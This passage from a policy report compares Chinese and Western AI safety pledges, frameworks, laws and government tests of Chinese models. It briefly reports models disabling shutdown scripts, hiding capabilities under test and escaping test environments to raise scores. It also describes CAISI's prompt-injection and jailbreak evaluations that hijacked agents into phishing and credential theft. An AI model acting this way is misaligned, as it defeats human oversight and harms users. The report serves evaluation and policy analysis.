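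The Seoul text has weaknesses too. Companies set their own thresholds and involve governments only "as appropriate", so a company can choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. The text also applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A follower such as Z.ai could argue that its models are not frontier AI yet, so the duties would not fully apply until it caught up. That would not excuse its failure to publish a framework, which all signatories promised to do by a fixed date.

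In July 2025, CAICT and its partners released a revised version of the Chinese commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. The revision did not change the first five clauses. The sixth now includes a commitment to study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is the closest the commitments come to covering biological weapons or cyberattacks, which the clause does not mention. A new seventh clause adds commitments to international cooperation and public education.

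The revision also removed the 2024 text's only reference to anything like loss of control, a call for companies to look for "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The new text still contains no thresholds and no duty to halt.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, report that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. This probably overstates the evidence. The revised text doesn't list company signatories, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes five companies joining the original seventeen but doesn't mention any leaving. A commenter on the article objected that companies had not yet been asked to sign the new version, and that DeepSeek was among those that disclosed their practices that July.

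### What the Chinese signatories disclosed

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT followed up on the commitments by asking signatories to send details by mid-March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Concordia AI, which promotes AI safety in China and works with several of the institutions involved, took this as a sign that CAICT was serious.

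In July 2025, a public website listed 43 practices disclosed by 18 companies, an average of about 2.4 each under a pledge with six clauses. CAICT reports that the practices cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with little detail about what any one company does.

CAICT's blue book shows more clearly where Chinese practice is strong. It describes how Alibaba manages risks to personal information, content, models and intellectual property throughout a product's life. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks, iFlytek audits code and tests its systems for intrusions, and a Tencent laboratory built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for known flaws. Most of this work would be familiar to the security department of any large software company.

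In its discussion of frontier risks, the blue book cites OpenAI as its example of a company that has set limits in advance. For tests of whether models deceive their developers, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI and the British evaluator Apollo Research. CAICT had collected the Chinese companies' own disclosures and had good reason to highlight them, so its choice of foreign examples suggests that it had few Chinese ones.

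Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked the 43 practices. CAICT suggests that future testing could verify what companies disclose, which implies that the disclosures are not yet verified. The alliance has also added pledges on narrower topics. Thirteen Chinese companies signed one on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Who has published a safety framework

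Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The original sixteen included only one Chinese company, Z.ai, and two from the Gulf, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records new signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified MiniMax as one of them. The Paris summit opened three days later, so these signatories had almost no time to meet the deadline.

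In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five have published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had none by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba broke no promises only because they had made none, which is not a reason to think them more careful.

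In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay. The decision is a better sign of care than a signed pledge, but unlike a framework, it gives outsiders no indication of what Z.ai would do with its next model.

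A published framework may also describe things that a company has not done. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI as still in the process, while the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear. These ratings draw on the companies' own survey answers. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which is hard to reconcile with its rating and is a reason to treat the other ratings with care.

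The frameworks vary in how well they would work. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with numerical thresholds but found that its framework covered few risks and did not explain what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold. The signatories in Seoul had promised both thresholds and a response to crossing them. Meta's framework was more complete, and the institute praised it as the only one with thresholds based on the harm a model could lead to rather than its score on a test. But the institute thought Meta had set the trigger for action too high, and it was unclear who at the company would make the decision.

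### Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines

China has a detailed safety framework, but it comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than a leading AI company. Shanghai AI Lab published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It has sections on identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, on setting thresholds, and on governance.

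The framework grew out of an idea that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had presented a year earlier. Under his "45-degree law", safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise along the diagonal. To apply this, the framework sets red lines, which mark intolerable levels of risk, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. If a model is between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict who can use the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

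Concordia AI lists the risks that these lines cover:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that a system carries out without human control;
- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

Shanghai AI Lab's framework covers about the same areas as the Western frameworks, and in places more. Unlike the Chinese industry commitments, it has both thresholds and a halt clause. Ignorance or a Chinese objection to red lines therefore can't explain why the commitments lack such a clause. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab are both members of CnAISDA, and the lab released its framework at the same Shanghai conference where CAICT presented the revised commitments without one.

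About ten months after the Shanghai framework's release, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a safety framework of any kind. They could have answered much of the criticism of their silence by announcing that they would follow the Shanghai framework, which was free and written for developers like them. One of them may use it internally, but a company can drop a private practice without outsiders noticing.

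The most demanding Chinese document comes from a state-backed laboratory, which counts against the idea that state-run developers care less about extreme risks. But that laboratory is not competing for the lead in AI, so it gives up little by promising to stop.

### How the Western promises to pause became weaker

Axios reports that reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said the weaker pledges had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

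Anthropic's change was the most prominent. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the matching safety measures in place in time. Version 3.0, from early 2026, replaced this with a narrower promise to delay when the company believes it has a significant lead and the danger is serious. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the more demanding safeguards for future models in the second group.

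Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. In its view, if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, though it credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits.

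OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. CAICT still describes that as the current rule in its blue book. The April 2025 revision replaced the old scale and allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

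Google DeepMind took a similar approach. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level unprotected. In the February 2025 revision, it said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good if only one company takes them. Securing one model's weights, for example, achieves less if a thief can get equally dangerous weights elsewhere.

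Under Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk, and would not release one at "high" risk until it had reduced the danger. A model reached the critical level only if it made a catastrophe possible in a way that nothing else did. By the summer of 2026, the reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had retreated.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made their caution depend partly on what competitors do. This is reasonable up to a point, because a company that stops alone while a rival three months behind carries on may delay a dangerous capability by only three months. But every company in a race can make the same argument by pointing to the others. The argument also suits the companies commercially, which is a reason to be wary of it even if it's correct.

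The Seoul text has no exception for competition. Signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and these companies have published their revisions. It is much less clear that they may change the commitment itself. Signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, and developing one is no more consistent with that promise after a competitor has done so.

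This retreat ties the leaders' behaviour to that of the followers. If the followers are less careful, as the premise holds, the leaders' frameworks give the leaders more room to relax their own standards as the followers close the gap. Standards at the frontier could therefore fall well before any handover. If they did, comparing the leading three as they are now with the developers who might replace them would overstate what a handover would change.

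### A detailed promise against a vague one

On paper, the Chinese signatories have kept their commitments better, but those commitments are also harder to break. Eighteen of the 22 Chinese companies reported on what they had done, and no one has caught any of them breaking a clause. Of the seven companies in the 2026 index that signed the Seoul text, five published a framework, and four of those five have since weakened a central part of it. The Chinese companies promised, for example, to set realistic baselines. A company can hardly violate that promise, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had lowered a baseline.

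The Western retreat was visible because the policies were detailed enough for the reviewers to compare old and new versions and identify which promise had gone. That visibility has some value, since it damages a company's reputation somewhat and gives staff, journalists and legislators a text to hold it to. Four companies changed their policies anyway, so they evidently found the consequences bearable.

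The remaining parts of the Western frameworks also matter more than the pause commitment they lost. The leading three developers still name specific dangers, test new models for them and publish much of what they find. Future of Life Institute reviewers complain that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. But the frameworks commit companies to looking for dangerous capabilities, which the Chinese commitments do not.

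The Chinese approach might still prove more durable. A ministry backs it, the text has already changed once, and an earlier pledge of this kind led to binding rules. If the next revision adopted the red lines from Shanghai, companies would find it harder to withdraw than Anthropic did, because the decision would not be theirs alone. The 2025 revision, however, moved only slightly in that direction.

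For now, written promises support the premise more than the overall scorecard grades do, at least for Chinese private companies. All three of those in the index lack a safety framework, as does Mistral, one of the three Western followers. If Meta or xAI took the lead, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its framework, even if the framework set high thresholds for action. If Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba did, they would have to wait and see what the company did when a model first proved dangerous.

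## Binding rules and technical standards

Before a company can offer the public a chatbot in China, it has to test the system and submit the results for government approval. Neither the European Union nor any American state requires this kind of approval. But the Chinese test mainly covers what a chatbot may say, while the newer Western laws address catastrophic risks. A Chinese developer can therefore be closely regulated and still have no clear legal duty to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

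### Registering a chatbot in China

China's central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully and uphold "core socialist values" in what their systems produce. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

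A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and registration with the CAC. Nearly every general-purpose chatbot falls into this class. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the training data, the answers and the refusals against a standard written by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee.
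2. It sends the CAC's provincial office the results, along with its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials in the province and then in Beijing review the file and put questions of their own to the model.
4. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch.

An app that only passes its users' questions to a registered model goes through a lighter procedure. Officials can order a company to fix a violation and can suspend its service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. They impose fines under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

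The measures exempt any development or use that does not serve the public in mainland China, so the registration system controls Chinese chatbots more than Chinese models. A company can train a powerful model, use it internally and sell access to it abroad without registering it. On a plain reading, uploading a model's weights to a foreign website is also exempt.

Newer rules add to these measures. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a brief in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes two from April 2026. One regulates AI companions that offer continuous emotional interaction. Since 15 July it has barred companies from providing virtual partners or family members to minors, and it requires parental consent for users under 14. The other requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects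 before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects also need a further review by experts. This rule could cover dangerous research before there is a product to register, but how much it does will depend on supporting standards that were still to be written. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law also added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found that the clause created no new obligations for developers.

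### How many failures a pass allows

TC260 set out the test in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but that matters little in practice. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, points out that a company must meet the CAC's standards to launch a model legally in China.

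The 2024 document gives these minimum samples and pass marks. The last column shows what they mean for a company that tests no more than it has to:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
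| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

A company must also skip any data source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, and keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. It checks answers by hand, by keyword and with a classifier, and each check needs its own sample of 1,000. The test in the last row of the table is meant to stop a chatbot from avoiding every sensitive subject. The model has to give acceptable answers to questions on topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

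These pass marks suit a regulator who wants to keep material such as rude jokes and banned slogans rare, but they are much too loose for severe harms, such as explaining a step in making a nerve agent. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, which is just good enough to pass. Someone who tries 20 such questions, each with the same independent chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

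Averaging the results across subjects makes this worse. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, but 14 of those risks need only 20 questions each. If a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, about ten will cover each of these 14 risks. A model could fail all ten questions on one of these risks, fail 5% of the rest, and still pass comfortably with about 94%.

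A dangerous-capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. TC260's test measures only how often an ordinary version of the chatbot gives a bad answer, so it would miss a dangerous skill that the model has but usually declines to use. Once a model's weights are public, that skill matters more than the chatbot's usual behavior.

### Which harms the test covers

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

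| Group | Risks | Examples | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | Content security |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | Ordinary harm to individuals |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets | Ordinary harm to businesses |
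| Breaches of other people's rights | 7 | Loss of privacy, damage to reputation or health | Ordinary harm to individuals |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers | Ordinary harm to users |

Eight of the risks are clearly matters of content security, and most of the other 23 would be familiar to a Western consumer-protection or civil-rights lawyer. None is a severe harm of the kind that safety frameworks address. The closest is the promotion of terrorism, but that concerns propaganda, and a model could explain how to culture a pathogen without promoting terrorism. A careful company could include questions about weapons under that heading or under damage to health, but the list doesn't require it to.

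In the general provisions of its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test questions, sample sizes or pass marks to this instruction, so a company could comply just by paying attention to these risks.

### TC260's frameworks from 2024 to 2026

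A separate series of TC260 documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, gives far more space to severe harm. The committee has released one each September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week and under the CAC's guidance. The frameworks are advisory and carry no penalties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

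The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), version 1.0 treated it as a distant possibility that TC260 could not rule out, in which future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that version 2.0 also proposed remedies, such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, quoted in China Daily, called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

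TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, and of others that recognised a test and hid what they could do. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges both human control and the value of safety tests. This view is close to what Western researchers have been writing.

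Version 1.0 already warned that AI could help malicious people obtain nuclear or biochemical knowledge. In version 2.0, TC260 described how extremists might use a model that can search outside sources, and advised developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. Version 3.0 adds a section on cyberattacks. TC260 expects attackers to give orders in plain language and perhaps to build autonomous weapons that spread. It also worries that an AI agent with a legitimate goal might on its own attack a computer system that blocks it.

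Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In it, TC260 recognised that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can train malicious versions more easily. It proposed little beyond better assessment of those flaws. In version 3.0, the committee acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It is nearly as critical of closed models, whose makers set safety rules that outsiders cannot inspect. That balance is convenient for China, whose main rivals sell closed models, but the complaint about the lack of outside scrutiny is fair.

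Agents and self-improving AI are the main additions in 2026. TC260 sorts the weaknesses of agents into four groups (permissions, planning, tool use, and memory) and devotes an appendix to managing their risks. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human foresight and control.

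How much this matters depends on whether the guidance turns into rules. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it. Version 1.0 offers some precedent. Within four months of its release, TC260 published a plan for turning it into technical standards, and rules for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the following autumn. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into rules much faster than the United States. Version 2.0 introduced a scale for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its five levels, which run from low to extremely serious and depend on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how many people use it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations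 to help draft a formal standard for that grading.

Labelling was easy to mandate, though, because it served the CAC's interest in controlling information and companies could comply cheaply. No comparable standard yet requires a developer to test for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

The closest example so far is the set of joint guidelines on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. They call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user, but they set no measurable standard that developers must meet.

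### What binds Western developers

Western law, by contrast, covers severe harm directly, but it mostly requires companies to assess the danger and disclose their findings, and leaves them to decide how much danger is acceptable.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
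| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Similar to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU; extra duties for the most powerful, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

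SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, whereas Chinese registration does not cover internal use.

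SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so the voluntary promises of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI now have some legal force. That force is limited because the law does not say how strict a framework must be. A company can relax its framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days, so the Western retreat from promises to pause would have been legal. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that spends billions on a single model. The larger deterrent is probably the public finding that the company broke its own framework.

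New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the act, which banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's.

The EU's rules are the most demanding of the three. A developer whose model poses what the act calls systemic risk must test the model, including with staged attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to setting risk levels in advance, getting outside evaluations in most cases, and sending a report to the EU's AI Office before launch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole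 code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the law.

Mistral signed the code, which is a reason to read its very poor scorecard results with some care. A signatory must give the AI Office a safety framework once its models are powerful enough, but it does not have to publish the whole document. Mistral, like the Chinese companies, may therefore have done work that reviewers could not see.

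European law also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. Models with published weights are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories. The Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, so it is too early to know how well these duties can be enforced against a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

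American state laws are less likely to cover Chinese developers because their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and Chinese companies have less of both. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. A company that reached the frontier with little computing power could fall below California's threshold even if its model were as dangerous as any the law covers.

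### Two governments' power to stop a release

Publishing a safety framework is little use if nobody stops a dangerous model. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop one, though indirectly, through export controls. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

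Two weeks later, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order worked quickly, but its legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown believes it was the first time the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, though the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. When the order was issued, Congress was considering a bill to grant this power, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order struck down.

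The department also did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and common to other models. In The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that officials had singled the company out. Its main point is that, without general safety rules, the government may have no option except private, one-off orders. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releases. On the day the restrictions on Mythos 5 were eased, another American developer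 gave its new models to a small group of approved partners first, at the government's request.

Beijing has more ways to intervene. The CAC can refuse to register a chatbot or suspend one already in service. In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one reason for the controls was to prevent autonomous malicious software.

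The strictest part of the draft concerns state secrets more than danger to the public. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on key sensitive national data and behind agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. A model that is good at biology but was trained on public papers would not obviously fall under that ban.

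Companies had to start registering certain transfers before the rules were final. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. So the process has not blocked open releases, and it isn't yet clear that officials check a model for dangerous abilities when a company registers. Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as a signal from Beijing that it could cut off the supply.

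Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would fit the danger better. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing technology into three tiers. Developers could release basic open-source technology after filing with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology vital to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban developers from publishing weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

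Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on such a system. They report that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea to a general audience in July, and that the commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. None of it was law when they wrote in August. They also quote an engineer at Z.ai who thinks publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people have the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale. That argument weakens as computing gets cheaper, and a small group might be able to learn something dangerous by running a model only briefly.

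On paper, a Chinese developer in the lead would face a government with clearer powers over its domestic services and growing powers over its exports. In practice, the United States, not China, has ordered a frontier model withdrawn because of its dangerous abilities. It could do so because Anthropic had kept the weights of the model, Fable 5. If the weights had been open, the order would have come too late, as would any Chinese order issued after publication. Cheung and Wang add that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights once a developer has published them. A government that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight model must act before release, so someone must have tested it by then. Whether Beijing would hold back a model more dangerous than today's depends as much on incentives as on legal powers.

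### Whose security comes first

Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that Western observers have been too quick to see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety as converging. He writes that the TC260 standard protects users in some ways but puts the regime's political security first. He cites sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard, which a key body in the standard's drafting helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism or extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry's safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard.

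Colville then tested three Chinese models on one of these subjects by asking, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with official initiatives. The test is tiny, but it suggests that the rules shape Chinese models' answers to users abroad as well as at home.

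He is right about the priorities. Sheehan and Singer, who are more hopeful about Chinese safety policy, agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. A chatbot that passes the test may be less safe for someone in Xinjiang because it passed. Still, the criticism is better evidence that China regulates the wrong things than that it regulates too little. We can't infer much from either point about whether DeepSeek's staff test their models for help with pathogens.

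The counterargument to Colville is that frontier risks are entering the standards system. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Lab published the framework with red lines. Concordia AI, a member of the group, reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. A month earlier CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. By September, according to AI Safety in China, the regulator itself had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

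If these efforts produced a required test, China would already have a way to enforce it. The CAC could add questions about weapons, or a proper dangerous-capability evaluation, to the assessment that companies already complete. It would also have to extend the requirement to models that a company publishes or uses without offering a chatbot in China. An American regulator would need a new law before it could require such a test.

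The new interest has produced few tests so far. The working group's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and grading, but not biological or chemical weapons. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 do not explicitly address frontier risks. CAICT's published results narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark. CAICT also publishes results without naming the companies, so careless developers are not publicly embarrassed. AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

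A general AI law could settle the matter, and three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted one. Two of the groups, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, now explicitly call for controls on extreme risks. But articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for a single national law, which would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. For now, a Chinese developer must prove before launching a chatbot that it rarely produces content that insults the state, but testing the chatbot's other capabilities is voluntary.

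## Government tests of Chinese models

Chinese law does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but the American and British governments have run some of these tests on Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done most of this work. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, covering DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI wrote the most recent report, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, with UK AISI. UK AISI has also tested Chinese models on its own.

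Only two of the five reports compare how well Chinese and American safeguards work. The others mainly measure what the models can do. A model's ability affects how much harm it could cause, but it is weak evidence of how careful the developer was.

### Planted instructions and harmful requests

CAISI's first report, from September 2025, covers models that DeepSeek has since replaced. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but two of the tests concerned safeguards.

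In the first, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read while working for their users. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

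In the second, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, while the American models responded to 8%.

DeepSeek could have found this weakness by trying the same well-known jailbreak before release. It may not have tested for the weakness, or it may have found it and not been concerned. It may also have relied on filters in its own app, which are not included with downloaded weights. The first explanation would show a lack of care in testing, the second in limiting harm, and the third in considering the effects of publishing the weights. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, but the headline figures are averages for groups of models, so they don't separate the effect of publishing weights from other differences between the developers.

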